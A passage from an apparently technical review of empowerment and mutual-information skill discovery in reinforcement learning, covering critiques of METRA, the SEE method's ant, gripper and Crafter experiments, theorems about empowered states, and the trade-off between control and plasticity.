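In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute Park and colleagues' account of why METRA works. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) In theory, the limit on the map applies to every pair of neighbouring states, but the algorithm enforces it only on average. After training an ant for 20 million steps, Zheng and colleagues measured 10,000 transitions and found an average squared length of 0.988, close to the limit of 1, with some transitions exceeding the limit. The map the algorithm learns is therefore only loosely tied to distance in time.

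They then show that METRA's rule for learning the map is approximately a lower bound on the mutual information between the skill and a pair of successive states. The bound has two parts:

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z − ln [average over random skills z′ of exp((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′)]

The first part is high when the movement matches the skill that produced it. The second part subtracts a score for how well the same movement would match a randomly drawn skill. METRA uses an approximation of both parts to learn the map, but only the first part to reward the policy.

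Leaving out the second part greatly increases the reward for long steps. With two-dimensional skills, a step of length 1 in exactly the right direction gets a reward of 1 from the first part alone and 0.76 from both together. A step of length 3 gets 3 from the first part but only 1.41 from both. The first part keeps growing with distance, but the total grows more slowly because the classifier can already identify the skill with fairly high confidence after a moderate step, so a longer one adds little information.

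Zheng and colleagues tested this on the ant. When they replaced METRA's rule for learning the map with the mutual-information bound, coverage stayed the same. When they rewarded the policy with both parts of the bound, the agent failed to discover useful skills. Mutual information can therefore account for how METRA learns its map, but the travelling depends on a reward that departs from mutual information. The first part of the bound is a lower limit on the mutual information between skill and movement minus the information that the map keeps about the movement. Maximising that difference is close to, but not the same as, maximising effective empowerment.

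The form of the classifier mattered as well. Zheng and colleagues tried three other ways of scoring how well a movement matches a skill. All were compatible with a mutual-information bound, but all performed very badly on the ant. If the number of bits alone explained the walking, the choice of scoring rule should have mattered much less. The rule that worked requires different skills to move in different directions on the map, which seems to favour sustained movement.

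Their own method, contrastive successor features, learns the map from the mutual-information bound and keeps METRA's reward. It also predicts the total future movement along each dimension of the map, instead of a single total reward. Across six tasks with ten random seeds each, it performed roughly as well as METRA. Both covered similar amounts of ground with the half-cheetah and the humanoid, but METRA was slightly better at keeping the humanoid at a goal. Ji and colleagues later built on contrastive successor features to estimate how empowering a state is.

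### What the agents started with

None of these experiments explicitly rewarded walking, but the designers supplied much of what makes walking a good solution. They chose bodies whose legs can push them across a floor, and a simulator that returned each body to the start before it tried the next skill. A robot learning this way in a laboratory would need a person or another skill to return it. Some of the simulations also ended an episode when the body fell. Park and colleagues did not use this rule, so learning to travel doesn't depend on it, although learning to balance may in the hopper's case.

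How the state is described matters most. In the experiments with camera images, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the agent could infer its location from what it saw. On a plain floor, two different places could look identical, and the agent would gain little by moving between them. They also chose two-dimensional skills for the ant and humanoid, which can represent position on a plane and not much else. They describe METRA as using no prior knowledge, which is true in the sense that they didn't restrict the agent's observations to its coordinates. But the coloured floor still made location visible, and the two-dimensional skills made it the most rewarding thing to represent.

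Under these conditions, agents learn to walk because walking leads to outcomes that are easy to distinguish or far apart in time. With a different description of the state, an agent trained with the same loop might learn to hold 50 poses instead.

This kind of skill discovery needs somewhere to practise but not a model that predicts what will happen. Other methods compute the mutual information with a model, which is hard to learn when observations are images or the environment is random. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) replaces the full model with a simpler one that predicts a compressed version of the outcome. The method maximises a substitute for the mutual information between skills and states, and the paper measures success by the size of the repertoire. In tests that included image-like observations and highly random environments, it learned about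 as many skills as the leading algorithm that was given the dynamics. This makes large repertoires more practical without a simulator, but whether a large repertoire includes a gait again depends on which differences between states the method counts.

### Walking with a task reward

Several of the best-known results combine skills with a task reward, so they are weaker evidence about what an intrinsic objective produces. Eysenbach and colleagues took the best DIAYN skill for each of their three bodies and continued training it on the usual task. These pretrained networks learned faster than networks that started from scratch. The graphs leave out the steps spent learning the skills, on the assumption that practice without a reward takes negligible resources or can serve many tasks.

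In other experiments, a second policy learned which skill to use and when. Park and colleagues' second policy chose a new skill every 25 or 50 steps and received a reward for reaching goals or, with the half-cheetah, for jumping hurdles. The agent had learned the movements without a reward, but the second policy's reward determined where the body went. Eysenbach and colleagues' half-cheetah also learned to clear hurdles this way, with a second policy that could switch skills every 10 steps.

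One can also add empowerment to the reward from the start. Yu and colleagues give a common formula for mixing an intrinsic reward with an external one:

r = λ r_intrinsic + (1 − λ) r_external

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Leibfried and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, went further and built both aims into the Bellman equation, the rule that defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that follow it. They proved that the combined equation has a unique solution and that repeated updates converge to it. They then derived learning algorithms for continuous control and reported that empowerment improved learning on difficult bodies, including the ant and a humanoid.

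The standard ant task already rewards running forwards, so an ant's direction in such an experiment, and perhaps its whole gait, may come from that reward. The result is evidence that empowerment can help an agent learn to walk when the task already rewards walking. Leibfried and colleagues suggest changing the balance between empowerment and the task reward during training, which they expect could improve final performance.

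## Ants, cubes and Crafter

Skill-discovery agents learn many movements, but their training gives them no reason to prefer one place to another. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use these skills to estimate how much control a state offers, then train a second policy to go where the estimate is high. Agents in small grids sought control in much the same way, but these worlds are too large to map, and the agent starts without knowing their rules.

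The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2026. Its code is public, but nobody seems to have published a replication or a critique yet, so the results rest on the researchers' own runs.

### Two policies in one episode

The method is called SEE, short for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It trains a seeking policy and a skill policy, and both act in every training episode:

1. The seeking policy controls the agent for 100 steps.
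2. The state it has reached becomes the starting state s₀. SEE draws a skill z at random, and the skill policy controls the agent for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns to name the skill from s₀ and a later state. The gap between the two states is random and averages 100 steps in the robot worlds and 20 in the game Crafter.
4. The skill policy earns more reward the better the classifier recognises its skill.
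5. A network learns how much of this reward a skill can expect from any given starting state. The average over eight random skills is the state's estimated empowerment, and the seeking policy receives it as its reward.

Suppose an agent in a room has four equally likely skills: walking north, south, east and west. From the middle, each skill leads to a different place, so the classifier can identify all four and each scores 2 bits. In the north-east corner, walking north and walking east both leave the agent where it is, so the classifier can give each only a 50 per cent probability. Those two skills score 1 bit each, and the average falls to 1.5 bits. The seeking policy therefore gets a higher reward in the middle of the room.

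The skills have to be trained in the places that the seeking policy visits, or their scores there mean little. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, each starting from the original position, the seeking policy ended up far from the centre of the ant's arena and from the gripper's cubes. It also collected few achievements in Crafter.

In theory, the estimate is a lower bound on a state's empowerment, and training can only raise it. Improving the skill policy while the classifier is fixed raises the estimate, and refitting the classifier to the new behaviour raises it again. The proof assumes a perfect classifier and exact policy improvement, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks provide neither.

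SEE uses this lower limit as its reward only in the last 20 per cent of training, so the estimate has its theoretical meaning only in that stage. For the first 30 per cent, SEE leaves out the comparison with randomly drawn skills, as METRA does, to encourage the agent to travel. It phases the comparison in over the next 50 per cent.

### An ant, a ball and three cubes

Ji and colleagues tested SEE with a simulated ant, a robot gripper and a character in Crafter. They chose the target variables for each test and trained the agent five times.

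| | Ant, everything counts | Ant, only the ball counts | Gripper and cubes | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target variables | 42 numbers, including joint angles and the positions of ant and ball | 2 coordinates of the ball | 9 coordinates of three cubes | 12 inventory items |
| Dimensions of a skill | 2 | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| Steps of seeking, then of one skill | 100, then 300 | 100, then 300 | 100, then 300 | 100, then up to 900 |
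| Training steps per run | 500 million | 500 million | 100 million | 1 or 2 billion |

When all 42 variables were counted, the ant walked from its starting corner to the central area of a closed arena and stayed there. Its skills then spread out from the centre in different directions. This matches the result for an empty grid, although the ant had to coordinate its legs and had no map of empowerment. The two-dimensional skills probably helped, as with METRA's ant.

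When only the ball was counted, the ant went to the ball and used its skills to kick and dribble it in different directions. During training, the ball reached 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre-square cells.

The two ant tests are good evidence of how much the target variables matter. The body, arena and algorithm stayed the same, but one agent learned to spread out across the floor and the other to move a ball. In the ball test, the ball started at the centre of the arena, and the ant started 80 per cent of the way from its usual position to the centre. An ant that simply went to the centre would also have reached the ball, so the kicking is stronger evidence than the ant's destination. Placing the ball in a corner would have shown whether the ant was heading for the ball or the centre.

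The gripper test avoids this problem, because the cubes lay in a corner of the play area and the gripper started far from them. The seeking policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked the cubes in different directions. For all the robot tests, Ji and colleagues measured distances in 128 new episodes per run. The paths they show come from single runs.

They compared SEE with two older methods that also seek states with high empowerment: Mohamed and Rezende's, and the linear-channel method of Zhao and colleagues. When all variables counted, agents trained with either older method barely moved. When only the ball counted, neither method consistently brought the ant to it. When the linear-channel agent did reach the ball, it sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the ant has less control over it. Agents trained with either method disturbed the cubes but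 didn't keep the gripper near them.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Neither method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions and tested them on a pendulum and on a ball in a box, with one run for each. The linear-channel method found the upright position and the centre of the box, but their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method found neither. Ji and colleagues say this broadly reproduces what Zhao and colleagues had reported. The older methods also measure open-loop empowerment, over fixed sequences of 30 or 100 actions, and a walking body may have little control to measure if it can't respond to its senses for that long.

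### More bits, worse behaviour

The textbook definition of empowerment, which takes the mutual information for one given starting state, failed for the ant with 42 target variables. To apply it, Ji and colleagues copied the state in which the seeking policy had stopped, ran newly drawn skills from the copy, and trained the classifier only on those runs. The classifier learned to recognise skills from tiny changes, so the estimated information was high even when the behaviour was trivial, and the seeking policy hardly moved. Skill-discovery agents that hold 50 different poses have the same problem.

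The version that worked trains the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere along an episode. It therefore learns a joint measure, which has two parts:

I(Z; S₀, S₊) = I(Z; S₀) + I(Z; S₊ | S₀)

Here Z is the skill, S₀ the earlier state and S₊ the later one. The last term is the textbook measure. The term before it is zero if the agent has just drawn its skill. But halfway through a northward skill, the ant is already north of where it began, so even the earlier state contains some information about the skill. Pairs of states taken partway through a skill are also more varied, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise particular starting states.

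The textbook version of empowerment did work when the target variables included only the ball or the cubes. Twitching a leg changes neither, so the choice of target variables had already ruled out that shortcut.

SEE's standard classifier scores skills by their direction on a learned map, as METRA does, but the map covers only the target variables. Ji and colleagues also tried a more flexible classifier, a general network that could combine the two states in any way. It gave higher empowerment estimates for the ant but worse behaviour. In the ball test, the ball reached only 280 cells, and the finished skills barely moved it.

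Ji and colleagues caution that estimates from different versions aren't directly comparable. Even so, the number of bits alone probably doesn't explain the ant's walk to the centre, which also depended on a classifier that couldn't exploit small differences. SEE limits the classifier further by adding random noise to its input, and the designers set the amount for each robot world. As with the pendulum, some noise is unavoidable, but the amount helps determine what the agent does.

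### A third of Crafter's achievements

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft. Every episode has a new world of 64 by 64 cells, with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees only the nearest part of this world. The player has to eat, drink and sleep, and can collect materials and make tools. Some tools are needed to make others. For example, the player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and has to make a wooden pickaxe at a table to mine the stone for it. At night, more zombies appear and the player sees less.

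Ji and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of Crafter that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in *Craftax* (2024). The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings, possessions and condition, and it can choose among 17 actions. A person playing without a break would need more than six years to take a billion steps.

Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. SEE's agent unlocked 7 or 8 of them per episode without any reward for them. An agent that acts at random unlocks two or three, judging by the scores Hafner reports. Agents trained with the game's own reward do far better. Matthews and colleagues found that after a billion steps such an agent reliably completed every achievement except collecting diamonds and eating plants.

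Ji and colleagues cite about 5.5 achievements as the best previous result for an intrinsic method "with the same training", though the conditions were similar, not identical. That result comes from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded an agent for reaching situations whose later course is hard to predict. (This is Faisal Mohamed, not the Shakir Mohamed who worked with Rezende.)

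| | SEE | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Achievements per episode | 7–8 | about 5.5 |
| Observations and actions | 1,345 numbers, 17 actions | the same |
| Steps of play | 1 billion in the text, 2 billion in the list of settings | 1 billion |
| Extra simulated steps | 0.9 for every step of play | none reported |
| Variables behind the reward | 12 inventory items | no restriction reported |
| Typical look-ahead | about 20 steps | one or two steps |
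| Learning algorithm | PQN with memory | PPO with memory |

The extra steps arise because SEE uses the textbook measure in Crafter, so it repeatedly copies a moment of the game and tries new skills from it. The simulator had run about 1.9 billion steps by the time the agent had played one billion, and about 3.8 billion by the time it had played two billion. SEE doesn't need the rules of Crafter, but it does need a world that it can copy, which a robot in a laboratory would not have. SEE's test episodes may put it at a disadvantage, because they last at most 1,000 steps, whereas the original game allows 10,000.

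The choice of target variables is probably a larger advantage. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists the game's achievements. Twelve are for obtaining a material or making a tool, which adds an item to the inventory, and four are for placing something, which uses items up. So 16 of the 22 achievements directly change the variables over which SEE measures control. The other six have no direct effect on the inventory: drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant, waking up, defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton. The agent never receives the achievement count, but its target variables are very well suited to raising it.

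The count also combines the results of both policies. In one episode that Ji and colleagues illustrate, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills planted a sapling, made a pickaxe, mined stone, built a furnace, slept and woke, or defeated an enemy. The seeking policy acts for only 100 steps and a skill for up to 900, so much of the score can come from behaviour that maximises effective empowerment.

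More achievements also don't always go with a higher estimate of empowerment. The standard schedule gave the highest estimate, but the agent unlocked the most achievements, more than nine, when Ji and colleagues left out the comparison with random skills throughout training. Its reward was then no longer a lower bound on empowerment. With the comparison in place from the start, the agent unlocked far fewer achievements. When they trained the classifier on the joint measure, the empowerment estimate collapsed while the achievement score remained high.

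### Gathering before making

Although the inventory gives gathering a direct value, the order of the agent's actions is still informative. Suppose the agent stands at a crafting table and can change its inventory only by making a pickaxe or a sword. With no wood, it has only one outcome, so its empowerment over the inventory is zero. With enough wood for both tools, it can make neither, only the pickaxe, only the sword, or both, which gives four outcomes, or 2 bits. The seeking policy is therefore rewarded for collecting wood before it has made anything.

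The agent's behaviour fits this account. The seeking policy gathered materials such as wood and saplings, and its estimated empowerment rose as it did so. Ji and colleagues describe the seeking policy as accruing empowerment and the skills as spending it. The agent had to learn from experience which possessions lead to more options, because nobody programmed a preference for wood over other items or told it that it needs a table before it can make a sword.

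SEE's agent looks ahead 20 steps on average, which limits the options that count. Hafner notes that a player may have to wait many hundreds of steps before harvesting a sapling. A planted sapling can still matter to the agent, but mainly because planting it immediately removes an item from the inventory.

### The house

Early in training, the agent also built what Ji and colleagues call a "house" out of plants and crafting tables. They say it did this at night, when enemies appear. Their main illustration comes from one training run, and selected images from the other four also show tiles the agent had placed, so it built something in every run. They don't report how often it did so, whether the structures kept zombies out, or whether the agent still built them at the end of training.

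A shelter would make sense for an empowerment-driven agent, since a dead agent can't change its inventory. A simpler possibility is that the agent builds because placing objects changes its inventory. Placing a table uses wood, and planting a sapling uses the sapling, so the classifier can easily recognise a skill that puts down many objects from the resulting inventory. An agent that did this without moving far would surround itself with objects whether or not it needed protection. In the block worlds of Salge and colleagues, by contrast, placing a block had no value in itself, because the estimate counted only where the agent could go. Comparing how often SEE's agent builds with and without zombies nearby would help to decide between the two explanations in Crafter.

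The timing raises another doubt. If "early" means the first 30 per cent of training, the agent built its house while the skill reward still lacked the part that makes it a lower bound on empowerment. Hafner also saw agents trained with the game's ordinary reward build houses, tunnels and bridges, which suggests that Crafter itself encourages shelters.

### Survival without counting health

SEE's agent learned to avoid and kill zombies and skeletons. This is better evidence of an indirect goal than its tool making, because the designers left health, hunger and thirst out of the target variables. Both policies still receive these values in their observations, so the agent can respond to hunger without any incentive to vary it.

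Death ends the episode, so an agent whose skill earns a positive score at each step collects more reward the longer it survives, much as the hopper did by staying upright. In Crafter, however, the rule that ends the episode is part of the game. Hafner made survival difficult because in many earlier test worlds an agent with an intrinsic objective could survive by doing nothing.

Ji and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. They report that it learned only survival skills, not the more complex crafting, but they give no figures. If the result holds up, SEE's tool making isn't just a by-product of trying to stay alive.

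The survival agent had no reward connected to its inventory, so the comparison doesn't show that the tool making comes from empowerment. A closer comparison would use an agent rewarded for staying alive and also for either obtaining each new item or reaching inventories it had rarely held before. Ji and colleagues report neither test. They also report no Crafter run in which empowerment covers the whole observation, so it is unclear how much the agent would still craft if the researchers hadn't singled out the inventory.

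## What has been proved about empowered states

Experiments like those in Crafter test one agent in one world, so they can't settle the more general claim behind empowerment, that an agent with many options will do well at tasks nobody has set yet. Salge and colleagues proposed this claim as the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" in their 2013 survey. According to the hypothesis, empowerment gives an agent a motivation that doesn't depend on any particular task, and the resulting behaviour helps with a range of goals. They compare empowerment to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open. People decide this without imagining how their lives would go with and without one.

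Salge and colleagues counted pole balancing and maze navigation as evidence for the hypothesis, but didn't think the evidence was conclusive. They also named a clear exception, which is that an agent that maximises empowerment won't go to a goal state with low empowerment. They left open when empowerment helps with a task that is specified only later.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove theorems that give a partial answer. They use their closed-loop version of empowerment, with skills z and a random stopping time set by the discount factor γ.

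### The radius of a set of futures

The first theorem needs a way to compare two probability distributions. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from q to p is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) log₂ [p(s′) / q(s′)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures, in bits, how badly a forecast q does on average when the true probabilities are p. If an agent ends up on the left nine times in ten, a forecast of even odds between left and right is 0.53 bits off. Swapping p and q changes the divergence, in this case to 0.74 bits, so it isn't an ordinary distance. The scores in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm are Kullback–Leibler divergences, and *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) derives mutual information as an average of them.

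Every policy that starts in state s leads to some distribution over final states, which one can call a future. Let P(s) be the set of all futures the agent can bring about from s. Ji and colleagues prove that

E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p‖q)

Suppose an observer has to forecast where the agent will end up without knowing which skill it has chosen. For any forecast q, some future in P(s) diverges from it the most. The best forecast makes this largest divergence as small as possible, and the resulting value is the empowerment of s. Geometrically, the best forecast is the centre of P(s) and the empowerment is its radius.

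The proof starts from an identity. For any set of skills and any forecast q,

average of D(p_z‖q) = I(Z; S′) + D(mixture‖q)

where p_z is the future that skill z produces and the mixture is the average of these futures. The last term can't be negative, so the mutual information is at most the average divergence, which is at most the largest one. No set of skills can therefore carry more information than the radius. Some set does reach it. When the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm stops, every skill in use has the same divergence from the mixture and no other skill has a higher one, so the mixture is the centre.

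In the earlier example of an agent that can stay or jump, the best probability of jumping was 40 per cent. Half the jumps fail, so the agent ends up in the first cell 80 per cent of the time. Both futures are 0.322 bits from this mixture, and that distance is the agent's empowerment.

The theorem also implies that the best repertoire consists only of futures at the corners of the set, because a future that blends two others is closer to the centre than the farther of the two. In a finite world, each corner is the best possible behaviour for some reward function, which is why Ji and colleagues could find skills for their grids by solving for random rewards. However, the best repertoire need not include the best behaviour for every reward function.

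How often an agent practises each skill also affects how much information it gets. In the example, an agent with two skills gets 0.311 bits if it uses them equally often, instead of the possible 0.322. Ji and colleagues prove that this loss disappears if z varies continuously, because the policy can assign 40 per cent of z's values to jumping. Five equally likely skills, two of them for jumping, would also avoid the loss here. DIAYN can lose information in this way because it keeps a finite number of skills equally likely, while methods that draw a direction at random can avoid the loss.

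The radius theorem holds in both deterministic and random worlds. It also holds in continuous ones if the policies meet a technical condition, although the radius there may be infinite. The theorem shows that an empowered state has a large set of futures. Ji and colleagues present it as proof that empowered states are central, which earlier researchers had only conjectured from correlations. But the centre in the theorem is a probability distribution over final states rather than a place where the agent can stand, and every state has such a centre, including the corners of a room. The theorem doesn't prove that an empowered state has short average distances to the others, which was the correlation that Anthony and colleagues had plotted. These two properties don't always occur together, as when the agent with a key valued the middle of its grid only once it held the key.

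### Fewer attempts with the right skill

The second result expresses empowerment as time saved. Suppose that the agent wants to reach a particular state and makes repeated attempts, each starting from s and ending at its own random stopping time. It can draw a new skill at random for each attempt or commit to one skill throughout. In a world with discrete states,

E(s) = max over skills of the average of [log₂ T(s′) − log₂ T(s′ | z)]

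Here T(s′) is the expected number of attempts before one ends in s′ when the agent draws skills at random, and T(s′ | z) is the expected number when it always uses skill z. The average is over the skills and the states they lead to.

The proof starts from the average number of attempts the agent needs, which is 1/p if each attempt succeeds with probability p. The logarithms of this number for success probabilities p(s′) and p(s′ | z) therefore differ by log(p(s′ | z)/p(s′)), and the average of this difference is the mutual information between z and s′.

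The choice of skill matters a great deal in a doorway, because an agent that goes left has almost no chance of finishing on the right. With a fixed horizon of three steps, an agent in the doorway between the two 3 by 3 rooms can reach 15 cells. If each skill leads to a different cell and the agent picks among them at random with equal probability, it needs 15 attempts on average to reach a given cell. With the right skill it needs one. Expressed as a logarithm, this 15-fold reduction is log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits. From the middle of a room, where the agent can reach 11 cells, the reduction is 3.46 bits.

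Ji and colleagues title this lemma "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states", but the equation doesn't establish that, since it holds for every state, including corners. With a horizon of one or two steps, the middle of a room still has higher empowerment than the doorway. The lemma explains why doorways can have high empowerment, and the maps Ji and colleagues calculated show that doorways do have it in particular grids.

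The equation measures the number of attempts, not steps, on a logarithmic scale. Any halving of that number therefore makes a one-bit difference, whether from 16 to 8 or from 2 to 1.

In a continuous world, the chance of hitting one exact state is zero, so there are no visits to count. Ji and colleagues therefore define a slightly different objective, in which the agent draws a new skill at each stopping time and continues from where it is. The information that the first skill carries about the later course of this process equals the expected reduction in *temporal distance*. Temporal distance compares how often the process visits a goal when it starts elsewhere with how often it does so when it starts at the goal. It remains well defined in continuous worlds, but the result applies to the modified objective, not to the empowerment that the agents in the experiments sought.

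### A minimum for rewards nobody has chosen yet

The third theorem comes closest to the usefulness hypothesis. The agent stands in state s with a set of skills. Someone then reveals a reward for each state, and the agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward at its stopping time. It can't adjust the skill or learn a new one. The average result over many random rewards is

J(s) = average over r of [max over z of the expected reward under z]

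The rewards are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so every state is equally likely to be good. An agent that commits to a skill before it learns the reward earns zero on average. J is therefore the benefit of choosing a skill after learning the reward.

In a finite world, Ji and colleagues prove that

J(s) ≥ I(Z; S′) / (c √(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where the mutual information is in nats, units of 1.44 bits. Each bit therefore guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34, on a scale where the variance of each state's reward equals the number of states. They have a reason for that scale. If one splits every state into two equivalent halves, doubling the variance leaves the distribution of the agent's returns unchanged.

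The proof has two steps:

1. The best skill does at least as well as the better of two fixed choices, a particular skill z and the mixture of all skills. Both average zero, so the average of the better one is half the typical gap between them. This gap grows with how far the future under z lies from the mixture.
2. Skills can carry a lot of information only if their futures lie far from the mixture. Standard inequalities turn this into a limit on the mutual information in terms of the same distances.

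This result supports the hypothesis for agents that wait for a task. It applies to any set of skills, whether or not they achieve the state's potential empowerment, so a skill-learning method in a finite world gets the same guarantee for the information its skills transmit. (Theorems about power-seeking run in the opposite direction, since they start from agents that already pursue a task reward.)

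The guarantee is weak in practice. The proof uses only the probabilities of the outcomes, so it also works for a fixed horizon, such as two steps in the 5 by 5 room. There, the theorem guarantees an average return of at least 1.27 from the centre, but the true average is 8.34. From a corner, the figures are 0.89 and 6.34. Ji and colleagues found that the bound became tighter as actions became more reliable and looser as the number of possible targets grew.

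### More bits but a lower return

A lower limit on return doesn't rank states, because a state with a higher limit may still have a lower true return. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting points. From the first, the agent can choose between two targets and always hits the one it chooses. From the second, it can choose among three targets, but it hits the chosen one with probability 23/30 and each of the others with probability 7/60.

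The first starting point has an empowerment of 1 bit. At the second, the best the agent can do is to use its three skills equally often, which gives

log₂ 3 − (uncertainty that remains once the skill is known) = 1.585 − 1.017 = 0.568 bits

For the returns, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rewards at the three targets. The expected reward of skill 1 is

(23/30) r₁ + (7/60)(r₂ + r₃) = 0.65 r₁ + (7/60)(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

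The last term is the same for all three skills and averages zero, so the average return is 0.65 times the average of the best of the three rewards. With a variance of 3, the best reward averages 1.466, so the return averages 0.95. At the first starting point, the best of two rewards with a variance of 2 averages 0.80, so the state with less empowerment has the higher return.

However, the example uses a different reward scale for each starting point, because it sets the variance equal to the number of targets. An agent choosing between two starting points in the same world would have the same scale at both. With a variance of 1 everywhere, the two returns are 0.56 and 0.55, so the order reverses and the state with higher empowerment also has the higher return. The counterexample holds on either scale if the agent hits its chosen target in the three-target state 8 times in 10, because that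 state then has the higher return.

| | Two targets, always hit | Three targets, hit 23 times in 30 | Three targets, hit 8 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.57 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Average return, variance equal to the number of targets | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Average return, variance of 1 for every target | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The two measures give different results because misses affect them differently. When the agent hits 8 times in 10, it gets 70 per cent of the return it would get from three perfectly reliable skills, but only 42 per cent of the information. Expected reward falls in proportion to the misses, but even occasional misses leave an observer quite unsure which skill the agent chose.

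In a deterministic world with a fixed horizon, this disagreement can't arise for rewards of this kind. Each skill leads to one state, so empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of states the agent can reach. The average value of the best of N independent rewards also rises with N. If the task is to reach one cell picked at random in the 5 by 5 room, an agent with two steps can do it 52 per cent of the time from the centre and 24 per cent of the time from a corner. So for exact calculations in such grids, ranking states by empowerment also ranks them correctly for tasks that favour no cell.

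### Many skills in a tiny region

In continuous worlds, even the lower limit can become meaningless. Ji and colleagues construct a world in which each of K skills takes the agent straight to its own target, where it stays. The stopping time comes before the agent has left with a probability of 1 − γ, and otherwise the final state gives the skill away. The empowerment of the starting state is therefore

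E(s) = γ log₂ K

This formula doesn't depend on where the targets are, so they can all lie within a distance ε of a single point. If they do, and the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the expected returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

With γ = 0.95, an agent with 1,024 targets within a centimetre of one point has 9.5 bits of empowerment, but its best and worst skills differ by at most 0.019 units of reward. An agent with two skills whose targets are ten metres apart has only 0.95 bits, but its skills can differ by up to 9.5 units. If the first agent's skills vary continuously, its empowerment is infinite and the difference in reward is still at most 0.019 units.

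This constructed case shows only that the guarantee doesn't extend to continuous worlds in general. Real sensors have limited precision, so an agent would need very good ones to tell a thousand targets apart in such a small space. But a similar shortcut also appeared in practice, with the ant that barely moved yet had a high textbook empowerment estimate.

### Rewards that favour some states

The last of these results drops the assumption that all states are equally likely to be rewarding. Rewards may now vary more in some respects than in others, and may be related from one state to another. The lower limit becomes

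J(s) ≥ √λ × I(Z; S′) / (c √(2π))

where λ is the smallest variance of the scaled rewards in any direction. A direction here is a pattern of rewards across the states. If there is some pattern that the rewards never follow, λ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Ji and colleagues prove that the return can then be zero, however much information the skills carry. An agent at a junction might be able to reliably reach any of 1,024 rooms. If every room holds the same prize, and only the size of that prize is random, choosing between rooms gains the agent nothing. The same agent would do well if the prizes were independent.

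The original theorem's conclusion also fails for smooth rewards, for much the same reason. The theorem treats the rewards of neighbouring states as unrelated, but a smooth reward makes them nearly equal, so controlling small differences in position brings almost no benefit. In both counterexamples, what the agent can control doesn't match what the task rewards. Empowerment depends only on what the agent can control, and the agent can't learn what the task rewards from its experience of that control.

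The designer can reduce the mismatch by choosing target variables. The proof of the lower limit works for any finite set of outcomes, so in Crafter one could apply it to the agent's inventory. It would then cover random rewards for particular inventories, but not rewards for health or reaching a place.

### Which reported behaviours the theorems cover

The theorems fit the small grids best because these worlds are finite, their rules are known, and researchers calculated empowerment exactly or from a large sample of skills. An agent that goes to the middle of a room, fetches a useful key or waits in a doorway reaches a state from which it can bring about more distinct futures. In the deterministic cases, it also improves its prospects for an unknown task that favours no state. The theorems also fit Salge and colleagues' staircases and bridges with respect to the agent's later position, although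 their agent estimated empowerment from a limited sample of action sequences.

Only the radius theorem applies directly to the pendulum, and it doesn't predict balancing. The balancing follows from how gravity magnifies a push. The guarantee about rewards doesn't cover the pendulum, the bicycle or the walking robots, because their states are continuous.

All the theorems describe the value of a state. They don't show that an agent will learn to estimate that value correctly, or that it can reach the state once it has done so. They also assume that the task arrives after the agent has reached the state, so they guarantee nothing for an agent that must do something on the way, such as finish a job before a deadline.

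### Control and plasticity

Another theorem concerns what an agent may give up by exercising control. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define *plasticity* as the extent to which an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent that always repeats the same action or follows a fixed sequence of actions has no plasticity.

To separate the two influences, they use *directed information*, which adds up step by step what the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations had already revealed:

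I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

I(A → O) measures the control that an agent actually exerts, its effective empowerment. Reversing actions and observations gives the agent's plasticity, I(O → A). The definitions apply equally to the agent and its environment, since each receives symbols and sends symbols back. The agent's plasticity is therefore the same quantity as the environment's empowerment. If two people play poker and each observes only the other's moves, the first player's influence over the second is the second player's plasticity.

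Abel and colleagues prove that over the same n steps

I(A → O) + I(O → A) ≤ n × min(log₂ |O|, log₂ |A|)

where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. The proof rests on a conservation law. All the information that the two streams share splits into a part that flows from actions to observations and a part that flows back. The total can't exceed the uncertainty in either stream, which is at most the logarithm of the number of symbols for each step. An agent with two actions that watches a lamp for ten steps has 10 bits to divide between controlling the lamp and responding to it.

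Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and a hidden coin toss sets the lamp. The lever becomes more reliable from room to room, until in the last one it controls the lamp completely. If the coin's odds slowly change, the mouse can track them in the first room but, they say, not in the last.

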